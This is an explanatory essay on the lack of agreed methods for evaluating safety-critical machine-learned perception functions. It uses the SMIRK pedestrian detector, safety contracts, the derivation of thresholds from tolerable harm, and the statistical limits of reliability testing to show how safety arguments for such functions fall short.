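# Why there is no agreed way to evaluate safety-critical AI functions, and what that does to safety arguments

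## Learned functions and the arguments that they are safe

A learned function is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing it from a specification. In cars, aircraft and mobile robots, such functions often do perception, taking in camera images and outputting the positions of pedestrians, obstacles or runways. A function is safety-critical if its failure can lead to death, injury or comparable harm. Before putting one into service, a maker usually has to convince somebody, such as a certification authority or an internal safety board, that it is safe enough. The maker does this with an assurance argument, a reasoned and checkable account of why a claim about a system holds, with its evidence and assumptions. A safety case is the documented assurance argument for safety, together with its evidence.

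Decades of practice have largely settled what goes into a safety argument for conventional software, but not for learned functions. The reasons are easiest to see in a concrete system.

### A pedestrian detector that can brake

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a pedestrian detection system with its safety case, because researchers lacked an open example of such a system with its safety case attached. The system, SMIRK, detects pedestrians using a car's forward-facing camera and can trigger the brakes. It runs only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

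A radar picks up an object ahead and the software computes the time to collision. If that time falls below four seconds, the current camera image goes to a neural network trained to draw a box around any pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If all the checks pass, the car brakes at full power. The team kept the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work, very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

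A miss occurs when the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian. A false alarm occurs when it outputs a box where no pedestrian stands. If the car brakes for a false alarm, the developers call this ghost braking. Either error can be fatal. The team rated the miss as the more severe hazard but noted that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, whereas a driver can do nothing about sudden ghost braking.

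To count such errors, testers need the right answer for every image, called the ground-truth label. SMIRK's simulator supplies these labels pixel by pixel. With real footage, people have to draw the boxes, and the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that some boxes end up missing, badly placed or in the wrong class. Engineers also keep some labelled images, the test set, out of training, because a detector may do well on the images it was trained on and badly on others. SMIRK's data contains eight simulated people, and the team split it by person, so the child, for example, appears only in the data for final verification.

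SMIRK's internal test set had 139,526 images, of which 135,139 showed a pedestrian. The network found 134,948 of these pedestrians and missed 191. Its recall, the share of pedestrians present that it found, was 99.86%. It also produced 711 false alarms. Adding the second network cut the false alarms to 20 but raised the misses to 212. No test result can settle whether 691 fewer false alarms are worth 21 more missed pedestrians.

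The counts are also less objective than they look. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the labelled box is at least half of the area they cover together. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the labelled box around a pedestrian stretched far downwards, probably because of a single pixel, so a sensible detection was counted as a false alarm. If that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response.

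### What an assurance argument for it looks like

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts the usual definitions, which come from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Assurance means having good reasons to be confident that a claim is true or will become true. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of an unambiguously defined property and on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within its limits. An assurance argument is a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim and includes the systematic arguments, the underlying evidence and the explicit assumptions.

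By this definition, "the detector is safe" is not a claim, because it does not include a property or a limit. "The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres" is similar to one of SMIRK's requirements and is closer to a claim, but it still lacks the required level of confidence.

Burton and Herd, who work on safety assurance at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, propose an argument structure with one top claim and five claims beneath it. For the detector, the top claim would be roughly that, within its operational design domain, it recognises pedestrians reliably enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. A small version follows, with SMIRK's evidence filled in where it exists.

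| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements on the detector are complete and strict enough | A hazard workshop; a formal inspection of the requirements by reviewers from the partner organisations | Missed pedestrians and ghost braking are the hazards that matter |
| The training and test data suffice | Statistics on distances, positions and types of pedestrian; manual checks of a sample | Eight simulated figures can stand for the pedestrians in the domain |
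| The design limits the effect of the detector's weaknesses | Fewer false alarms once the second network rejects unfamiliar images | Objects that could fool the detector will look unfamiliar to the second network |
| The trained detector meets its requirements | Recall and false-alarm counts on held-back images; 38 simulated road scenarios | The test images resemble the images in use |
| Weaknesses that appear in operation come to light and get repaired | For a car on sale: monitoring, recorded data, controlled updates | The maker can notice a miss that caused no accident |

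Burton and Herd also attach assumptions to the top claim about the environment, the quality of the sensor readings, and hardware faults and ordinary software bugs, which a separate argument has to cover. Like most safety arguments, this one is inductive and not a proof, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence in the middle column supports the claim on its left. The argument is also large in practice. SMIRK's full safety case comprises 34 artefacts, although it covers only one pedestrian on an empty road.

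### Why conventional justification does not carry over

Conventional safety software is justified by a chain of steps that anyone with the right training can check. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes this chain for aviation. Engineers first write down all the requirements. Programmers then implement them, and under the standards every requirement must be traceable to code and every line of code to a requirement.

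In SMIRK's hand-written parts, for example, the requirement that braking logic should activate when the time to collision drops below four seconds corresponds to a comparison in the source code. A reviewer can read the code and check the number, and a tester can try 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that their tests have executed. If tests derived from the requirements never execute a branch, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains unintended code. Together, these steps give grounds for saying that the software does what its developers intended and nothing else.

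For the neural network, the chain fails at the first step, because developers cannot write complete requirements. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look under all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers collect millions of images and assume that the data will complete the requirements. The National Academies say that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between their labels. This assumption is much weaker than a written requirement, and some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying it.

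Traceability is lost too, because the trained network is a very large arithmetic expression in which no weight corresponds to "pedestrians seen from behind" or to any other requirement. Code review is still possible but much less useful. The program that runs the network is short, and reviewing it can show that the arithmetic is correct but not whether the network recognizes pedestrians. Structural coverage also becomes less informative, since a typical image network performs practically the same operations on every picture, so one photograph may execute nearly all of the code. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed branches, and Borg and colleagues mention several test generators designed to increase this count. But an inactive neuron does not point to a missing requirement in the way that an unexecuted branch does.

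Mathematical proof can establish certain narrow properties of a learned function, for example that the output stays the same when the pixels change by less than a given amount. The National Academies judge current methods to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, and changes that matter on the road, such as a change in the weather, often do not reduce to simple pixel disturbances. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, go further and suggest that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Stating such a property formally would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and machine learning was used because no such definition was available.

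Much of safety engineering still applies. Hazard analysis works as before because it concerns the whole car, and the radar logic and brake control around the network are ordinary code. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that conventional static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) helps with the libraries and tools that process the training data, where a bug can affect the network's accuracy.

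A deeper explanation for the break appears in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a week-long expert seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, in April 2024. For conventional hardware and software, engineers have fault models, which are validated theories of how a system works and fails, based on physical laws for hardware and logic for software. Engineers use these theories to decide what to control and what to test. The participants concluded that no theory of how learned models operate is yet good enough to ground convincing verification. According to the report, engineers currently rely only on test evidence when they argue that learned components are safe. Testing is one of several kinds of support for the safety of conventional software, but most of the argument for the detector depends on it, and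 there is no theory for determining which tests would be enough.

### No agreed set of methods

Burton and Herd wrote in 2023 that there is "no industry consensus for which set of methods are sufficient" for evaluating a learned function in a safety-critical context, with the relevant safety standards still in development. Methods exist, and Borg and colleagues cite a review that found 217 primary studies on certifying safety-critical systems with machine learning. But engineers have not agreed on which combination of methods yields sufficient evidence, meaning evidence that, if valid, justifies accepting a safety claim at the level of confidence required by the risk.

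Real safety arguments mix measured quantities with qualitative reasoning. As a result, Burton and Herd note, it is not always obvious what level of residual risk an argument has established, and the answer often depends on expert judgement and on well-established chains of argument in safety standards.

SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy comes from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York guidance that the team followed, and the team checked the figure in its own feasibility analysis and system tests. An earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false alarms. These sources are respectable, but none of the percentages is an accident rate. To convert "7% of pedestrians missed" into people hit per million kilometres, somebody has to judge how often people step into the road, how often the driver reacts in time, and whether misses tend to occur in runs. The camera delivers ten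 images a second, or forty in four seconds. If misses were independent, the detector would almost never miss the same person in all forty. But if something about the person's clothing causes the miss, forty misses in a row may be almost as likely as one. The team partly addressed this by limiting misses within sequences of five images, but the choice of five images and a 99% threshold is also a judgement.

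The other difficulty is whether the evidence is valid, meaning that a result is sound and bears on the claim it is used to support. Burton and Herd observe that without agreed methods, an assessor can question the validity of the evidence itself. In SMIRK's tests for false alarms, the only objects other than pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. An assessor might accept every number and still doubt that the results apply to a dog or a road sign, and Borg and colleagues concede that simulated data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples. If there were an agreed method, the dispute would mostly be about whether the team had followed it. Without one, developers have to defend their choice of method in every safety case.

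Borg and colleagues claim to have shown sufficient evidence for SMIRK's learned component, and for a simulated empty road the claim is at least arguable. But they also point out that safety standards let each organisation decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. For example, their pedestrian tests had 2,430 possible combinations of speed, distance, angle and so on, and the team ran 25 of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurred at least once. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of tests, but another team could reasonably have required every triple, or a search for scenarios that cause collisions, which Borg and colleagues call a useful complement.

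Burton and Herd's sentence is an observation by two specialists, not a survey result. The Dagstuhl participants saw the same gap in 2024. They found no consolidated view on safety metrics for learned components, called coverage criteria hard to define, and asked for a consensus on metrics across industries. This is weaker support than independent agreement would be, because Burton was among the contributors and the report summarises discussions without attributing them.

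The National Academies reached much the same conclusion in 2025, finding "major gaps in both the science and practice" of testing and evaluation, both for learned components and for the systems around them. They report that most machine-learning research evaluates the component alone, and usually only its accuracy, while the literature, standards and engineering practice offer little on how to evaluate a component once it is part of a vehicle or machine. They add that generalised performance metrics are generally not enough to judge safety, and that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them discount rare events.

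Publications from 2026 support the same conclusion, though less directly. In a systems-engineering report, SERC (2026) still has to urge testers to go beyond static performance metrics and deliberately search for conditions that break the safety assumptions. The New Lines Institute (2026), writing more about practice than method, argues that the difficulty of integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications has sharply limited the technology's productive impact and will continue to do so.

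## What a sufficient evaluation would have to show

Nobody can judge whether evidence is sufficient until the claim is precise enough for evidence to count for or against it. Burton and Herd state the claim as a safety contract, an idea from contract-based design. In that approach, engineers guarantee how one part of a system will behave as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions.

### The safety contract

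In symbols, the contract is:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The line means that for every input that meets the assumptions, the model's output meets the guarantees. I is the set of all inputs the model could receive, and i is any one of them, such as a camera image. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the system. For SMIRK, these include daylight, a country road and at most one pedestrian. M is the trained model and M(i) is its output, for example a set of boxes. G(i, M(i)) is true if this output meets the guarantees, for example that the model locates every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres.

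If an input violates the assumptions, the contract puts no condition on the output. SMIRK's contract assumes daylight, so no detector output for a night-time image can break it. Narrow assumptions make a contract easier to fulfil, but someone then has to show that the system never operates at night.

No realistic perception model fulfils the contract for every input, because some errors always remain. Burton and Herd therefore weaken it to a condition on probabilities:

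(sum of p(i) over all i with A(i) and G(i, M(i))) ÷ (sum of p(i) over all i with A(i)) ≥ AC

Here p(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, and these probabilities add up to 1. The denominator is the total probability of the inputs that meet the assumptions. The numerator includes only those for which the output also meets the guarantees. Their ratio is the share of successes, weighted by how often each input occurs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines the acceptance criterion, AC, as the lowest tolerable probability that the model fulfils its guarantees. A tolerable failure rate of one in 10,000 corresponds to an AC of 0.9999.

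Whether a detector passes can depend on the weighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector fails on 0.1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, it fails on about 0.3% overall and meets an AC of 0.99. If 5% are foggy, it fails on about 1.1% and does not meet it.

Each hazard needs its own contract, because preventing missed pedestrians requires a different guarantee from preventing ghost braking. Burton points out that the resulting criteria can conflict, so developers have to optimise across them.

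An evaluation is sufficient if it justifies believing this inequality for every hazard, with the confidence the risk requires. Nobody can check the inequality directly, because engineers never know p(i) exactly for a setting as complex as road traffic and often cannot observe whether the guarantees hold. In practice, they count failures in a finite set of samples, which treats all samples as equally likely, and replace the guarantees with measurable properties such as recall or robustness to sensor noise. Burton and Herd reduce the problem to asking which samples represent the input domain and which combination of properties best represents the guarantees. Burton calls the inference from the measured properties to actual performance a "leap of faith" and describes the task of assurance as making it as small as possible.

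### From tolerable harm to a threshold

The acceptance criterion has to come from a decision about how much harm is tolerable, not from the model. Four steps lead from that decision to a number a tester can measure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through them for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if it detects one.

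Someone must first choose a tolerable rate for the harmful event. Aviation guidance ties this rate to the severity of the worst credible effect. The assessment that Pai builds on rates a lost or faulty alert as minor, which allows one occurrence per 1,000 flight hours. This rating assumes that pilots watch for the signs themselves and the alert only adds a layer of protection. An engineer who expects crews to start relying on the alert could argue for a higher severity, which would change every later number. For cars, ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal but lets the manufacturer set the value. Manufacturers might choose different benchmarks, such as the average driver or a sober, attentive one. Burton and Herd add that stakeholders have competing definitions of acceptable residual risk.

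Engineers next allocate part of the tolerable rate to perception, using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into the harmful event. Pai's example allows four missed signs per 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, so the limit becomes two misses per 10,000 signs. Including a network in the tree departs from usual practice, because aviation guidelines assign failure probabilities to hardware and deliberately avoid them for software. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so it does not fail at random as a worn part does. Pai argues that its wrong outputs still occur with certain frequencies, because the images that cause them do.

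With a pedestrian detector, the allocation also depends on the driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the makers tolerate one collision due to a missed pedestrian per 50 million kilometres, and that somebody steps into the car's path every 10,000 kilometres, or 5,000 times over that distance. If drivers brake in time in nine cases out of ten, 500 encounters depend on the detector, and it may miss one pedestrian in 500. If drivers who have grown used to the system brake in time in only half the cases, it may miss one in 2,500. Two teams could therefore agree on the tolerable harm and still require miss rates that differ by a factor of five, because they disagree about how often drivers will brake in time.

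The third step relates the budget to the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. Pai's system uses twelve images from each approach and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. Pai assumes that every image has the same miss probability and that misses in different images are independent. The binomial formula then gives the probability of too few detections among the twelve.

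The last step is to set the threshold. Pai requires six detections out of twelve and a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image, so recall in testing must be at least 0.9. With six detections, a miss probability of about 0.124 would just meet the safety objective, so the requirement includes a margin. The recall needed also depends on the choice of six. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss about 17.7% of images, and if the system needed seven, only about 8.7%. The same safety objective is therefore compatible with a required recall of anywhere from 82% to 91%. Requiring fewer detections would normally increase false alerts, but Pai leaves false positives to future work and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier derivation for the same braking system used a different probability distribution and produced a requirement of five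 detections and a miss probability of 0.19.

The independence assumption is the weakest point in the derivation. Pai accepts that it is false, since successive images of the same sign resemble each other, but defends it as a way of setting requirements, provided that testers later verify the system on real, correlated sequences. This defence works only if they verify the budget per taxi operation as well as the recall per image. A network could miss one sign in ten in every image of that sign, perhaps because the sign is faded, and detect all the others every time. Its recall would be 0.9, exactly as required, but it would fail to report one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

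Even so, Pai's derivation fills a gap. Pai observes that Burton and Herd's argument structure requires valid safety-related metrics as evidence but gives no method for obtaining them. In 2023, Burton and Herd themselves listed target values for common machine-learning metrics as an open research question. Pai believes no earlier paper systematically related system safety to model performance. The method makes every assumption visible, so an assessor can dispute each one, but the severity rating, budget, confirmation rule and margin remain matters of judgement.

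Another line of work avoids the per-image threshold. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts*, which assign to each true state of a vehicle a set that contains every output the network might produce in that state. If engineers can prove that the vehicle stays safe for any output in the set, for example that it stays in its lane, they have derived the requirement on the network from the safety of the whole system. The proof covers only environments in which the network's outputs stay inside the set, and engineers still need evidence that they do. The approach probably suits position estimates better than pedestrian detection, because a set that includes "nobody there" leaves the car few safe actions other than driving slowly.

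### Choosing what to count

The contract also leaves open what counts as one input. If it is a single image, the guarantees can cover only single images, whereas a car brakes for a person its camera has recorded many times. Burton's example criterion for pedestrian recognition requires correct detection of each pedestrian in the critical range "within any sequence of N images", with a hit rate and positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. The length of the sequence, the critical range and the rates must be set for each application.

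An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Three detectors process recordings of a car approaching 100 pedestrians. Each pedestrian appears in 40 successive frames and is within the car's braking distance in the last 20. Detector A never finds four of the pedestrians, perhaps because of their dark coats, and finds the other 96 in every frame. Detector B is weak at long range, so it misses every pedestrian in the first eight frames but finds them all after that. Detector C misses each pedestrian in every fourth frame.

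| Measure (invented data) | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall per frame | 96% | 80% | 75% |
| Recall per pedestrian: found in at least one frame | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall per sequence: found in at least three of five successive frames | 96% | 75% | 100% |
| Recall per frame, within braking distance only | 96% | 100% | 75% |

Detector A has the highest recall per frame, which a standard test report would most likely include, but it is the only one of the three that never detects some people. C ranks last on that measure but first per sequence, where B ranks last. Within braking distance, B ranks first.

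Which of them is suitable depends on how the rest of the car uses the detections. If the software brakes after three detections in five frames, C works for every pedestrian in the data. If the software needs an unbroken track to predict where a running child will be a second later, C's gaps at close range are a serious problem and B is preferable. Burton argues more generally that later processing steps can filter out scattered errors but may not catch consecutive ones, which limits the value of the usual benchmark averages.

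None of the four measures is safe to use alone. Recall per pedestrian counts a single detection in the last frame as a success, even though that is much too late. Recall within braking distance is also flawed, because a car that first detects a pedestrian inside that distance can brake to reduce the impact speed but can't stop in time. An engineer could reasonably want a cut-off further out, but would then have to decide how much further.

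Real detectors can also change rank when the metric changes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, compared nine published detectors on a public set of driving scenes, counting only cars. They weighted each object by how near it was, how closely it would pass the vehicle and how soon. Each weight fell to zero at a cut-off, and they tried 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking differed from the standard one in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the object's true centre, and in 1,425 when the limit was four metres.

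These counts overstate the practical effect, because many of the nine detectors were nearly tied before the weighting. In one setting, the detector that led on the standard score was ahead by 0.874 to 0.872, and after the weighting it trailed by 0.884 to 0.891. With the half-metre limit, the two camera-only detectors came last under every combination. Ceccarelli and Montecchi leave the choice of cut-offs to the requirements of the application, so whoever sets those requirements can change which detector ranks first.

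Other safety-weighted measures have had mixed results. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) splits recall by how likely each object is to collide with the vehicle, and *USC* (2022) found many unsafe detections in its experiments that the standard average had not shown. But in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the same detector, out of three older ones, came first on both the usual measures and the safety score, and the safety score showed a clearer gap between it and one of the others. In a rural scene from that test, a distant object that hardly any detector found had lowered the usual scores, although it did not matter for safety. A safety-weighted measure does not always change which detector is chosen, but developers cannot know whether it will without computing it.

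An average can also hide the conditions in which a detector fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day, and write a separate guarantee for each. A current detector they tested on public driving images found 65% of all labelled people, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues that every performance requirement should state the operating conditions in which it has to hold. Somebody still has to decide which situations to distinguish and what recall each needs. Herd and colleagues also count every labelled person equally, whether or not the car could have hit them, so their figures show where the detector is weak but not how dangerous the weakness is.

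### Intended and specified behaviour

All of these measures take the written guarantees as given. Burton and Herd use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. The gap arises when those intentions, often implicit and ambiguous, are more varied than what the engineers have written down. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from a person who understands the situation to a machine that does not.

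Burton lists what a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves out: what characterises a pedestrian, at what distance and with how much of the body hidden the system must detect one, and how many consecutive errors it can make before the car does something unsafe. Suppose the team defines a pedestrian as "a person standing or walking". This excludes a child on a scooter and a man who has fallen in the road, although everybody involved would want the car to brake for them. If the people labelling the test images follow the definition, they draw no box around the man on the ground. The detector can then miss him without lowering its recall, and can still meet its acceptance criterion with very high confidence.

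Collecting more data of the same kind does not help with this. Burton and Herd describe a specification paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot specify the behaviour they want, but to show that the resulting system is safe, they have to specify the conditions under which it is safe. If they rely on data from the same source to specify those conditions, the test data may have the same omissions as the training data.

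Burton and Herd recommend two ways to narrow the gap. Engineers can simplify the requirement so that the car has to detect every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. Or they can restrict the environment until they understand it well enough. But a car that stops for every obstacle may also stop for a drifting plastic bag, which brings back the hazard of ghost braking, and a car limited to a restricted environment is less useful. The gap can also widen after release, as streets and vehicles change and the original assumptions about the inputs no longer hold.

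*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies this thinking to a braking system much like SMIRK. It treats a failure as a misalignment between what stakeholders expect, what the developers assumed about the domain, and what the system does. This helps sort failures, because retraining the network is an obvious remedy only when the fault is in what the system does. If the developers never expected people to lie in the road, they have to change the requirement before they change the model.

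### Target, measure and method

Suppose an assessor rejects a safety case for a pedestrian detector with a reported recall of 90%. The assessor might object to the target, the measure or the method of measuring, and each objection needs a different kind of answer.

If the dispute is about the target, the assessor believes it allows too much harm, for example because a detector may miss one pedestrian in 500. No test can settle this, because the question is how much risk to impose on people for what benefit, and engineers have no special authority over that. A regulator can settle it by decision, as aviation guidance does by setting an allowable rate for each severity of failure. An engineer who finds a rate too lax can still work with it.

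Another assessor may accept one in 500 and deny that recall per frame matters much. This dispute about the measure is partly empirical, since researchers could run many detectors in a simulated car and see which measure best predicts the collisions. Burton asks for this sort of evidence: anyone who proposes a method should show that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures, as well as evaluating a particular property of the model. Burton complains that the machine-learning community has mostly optimised single properties, and that the resulting metrics are too fragmented to show whether they could ever add up to an acceptable level of safety.

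Two engineers can also agree on the target and on the measure, such as recall within braking distance, and still obtain different values for the same detector. One may test in a simulator while the other uses road footage, or one may sample images at random while the other searches for the hardest cases. Taken literally, Burton and Herd's remark that the industry has no consensus on a sufficient set of methods refers only to this disagreement about methods. But a method can only be sufficient for showing that some measure reaches some target, so agreement on methods would help little while the measure and target remain unsettled. Burton expects no single set of methods and metrics to suit every application, though proven sets may emerge over time for particular applications and techniques.

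People easily mistake one kind of dispute for another. When a team cannot agree whether SMIRK's second network is worth its extra misses, the dispute is about the target. The team may try to settle it by running more tests, but these would only give more precise counts of both kinds of error.

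## How far counting test results can go

Once a team has settled its target and its measure, the most direct way to evaluate the function is to run many tests and count the failures. A standard formula turns the count into an upper limit on the failure probability, and two assessors who accept the same assumptions will calculate the same limit. For conventional software, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

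### Tests without a failure

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in every test, and the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next. It then passes a single test with probability 1 − p and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that wants to claim a miss probability below p runs the risk that the detector is no better than p and passed by luck. To keep that risk at 5%, the team needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives:

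n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. If the team allows one or two misses, a detector at the limit is more likely to pass, so the team needs more tests.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests with no miss | Tests with one miss | Tests with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
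| Below 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | about 6.3 million |

One miss therefore doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests needed by 58%. The team also has to decide in advance how many misses it will allow. Suppose it plans to accept the detector after 2,995 tests without a miss, but if one miss occurs, it extends testing to about 4,740 and accepts the detector as long as there are no more. A detector whose miss probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

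The 95% means that a detector at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a detector that has passed is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to a network that recognises stop signs. They want the probability of a dangerous miss to be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence, and they assume a test set of 100,000 images of stop signs. A network exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, so they accept the network only if it misses fewer than 149. The calculation assumes that every label is correct, that the images are a representative sample of public streets in Germany, and that nobody uses the network anywhere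 else.

### Frames and encounters

Video breaks the independence assumption, because successive images of the same person are almost the same test. Suppose a team has 3,000 images from 75 approaches to a pedestrian, 40 from each, and the detector finds the pedestrian in every image. If the team counts images, it can claim a miss probability below 0.1%. But if whatever makes the detector miss a person, such as a dark coat, stays the same throughout an approach, the team has run only 75 tests and can only claim a miss probability below 3.9%.

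The truth usually lies somewhere in between, and statisticians express it as an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be as informative as the correlated ones. For groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 146 independent tests. Even with ρ at 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 612, and the limit the team can claim is five times weaker than if it counted each image as an independent test.

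A team can't estimate ρ from a test in which the detector missed nobody. It could take the value from an older version that missed more people, but it would have to assume that the new version's misses cluster in the same way. The cautious alternative is to count each approach as one test, which makes testing much more expensive. Recording ten times as many images a second would add almost no information.

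Separate approaches can also resemble one another, because the team may have filmed them on the same street, on the same afternoon or with the same people. SMIRK's 135,000 or so test images with a pedestrian show only eight simulated people, so they amount to at most eight tests for a weakness related to clothing or build, though they may amount to a great many for one related to distance or position. The right number depends on what causes the misses, which engineers often don't know for a learned function.

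### The mix of conditions

The formula also assumes that the tests include each kind of input as often as it occurs in real use. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 10% in rain at night. If rainy nights make up 2% of its use but only 0.2% of the test set, the test results will understate its overall miss rate.

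In use: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.30%

In the test: 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 10% ≈ 0.12%

The true miss rate is two and a half times the measured one. More tests with the same mix would not reveal this, because the measured rate would only get closer to 0.12%. If the team used the acceptance rule from the stop-sign example, with 100,000 images and a limit of 0.2%, the detector would miss about 120 people and pass comfortably. The team would then claim with 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.2%, when it is actually 0.3%.

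The team could correct for this by estimating the miss rate separately for each condition and weighting each rate by that condition's share of real use, but the result would be imprecise. Only 200 of the 100,000 images are from rainy nights, with about 20 misses among them. The 95% interval for the miss rate on such nights runs from about 6% to 15%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.22% to 0.40%. To narrow this range, the team would have to collect far more images on rainy nights than in proportion to real use. The plain miss rate for the whole test set would then be higher than the rate in real use, so the team could no longer quote it.

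Reweighting works only if someone has identified rain at night as a separate condition and knows what share of encounters with pedestrians happen in it. The share of driving hours won't do, because fewer people walk in the rain.

Kläs and colleagues also consider use outside the intended conditions, for example when a car crosses from Germany into France or the authorities redesign the stop sign. No test set can represent everything that might happen in such conditions, so they assume the network fails every time. If 0.05% of use falls outside the intended conditions, the miss rate in testing has to stay below about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. The number of misses allowed in 100,000 images falls from 148 to roughly 105. Kläs and colleagues concede that the 0.05% usually can't be estimated from statistics alone, and they would combine records of past vehicle locations with deliberately pessimistic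 expert estimates.

### Changing the model

A team that finds misses will normally retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier results apply only to the old network and, strictly, the count goes back to zero. Reusing the old test images would also give weaker evidence, because they are no longer a fresh sample. The team has studied the misses and will probably keep whichever new version does best on those images.

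For conventional software, engineers have tried to avoid starting again by using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after its first repair to less than 0.1% after its sixth. They took one failure in a billion ten-hour flights as the requirement for life-critical systems. The model predicted that the program would need 23 repairs to meet it, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

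Growth models are probably even less dependable for learned functions. Programmers can often confine a repair to a few lines of code, but a network retrained to detect more cyclists may start to miss pedestrians it used to detect. A smooth trend over past versions is therefore weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

### Limits known since the 1990s

Butler and Finelli's main calculation, which does not involve repairs, considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies running in parallel they would wait 114 years. Faster computers shorten the wait only if the tests can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli expected this to be rare for control software, which usually makes full use of its computer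 and receives ten or more inputs a second.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but only if there is evidence that the redundant parts fail independently. If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, they both miss the same person only once in a million. The team could then test each detector about 3,000 times instead of testing the pair three million times. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Similarly, two networks trained on similar images may well miss the same person in the dark. Establishing independence at the required level would take the same tests that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. A year without a joint failure, for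 example, shows only that joint failures occur less than about once a year.

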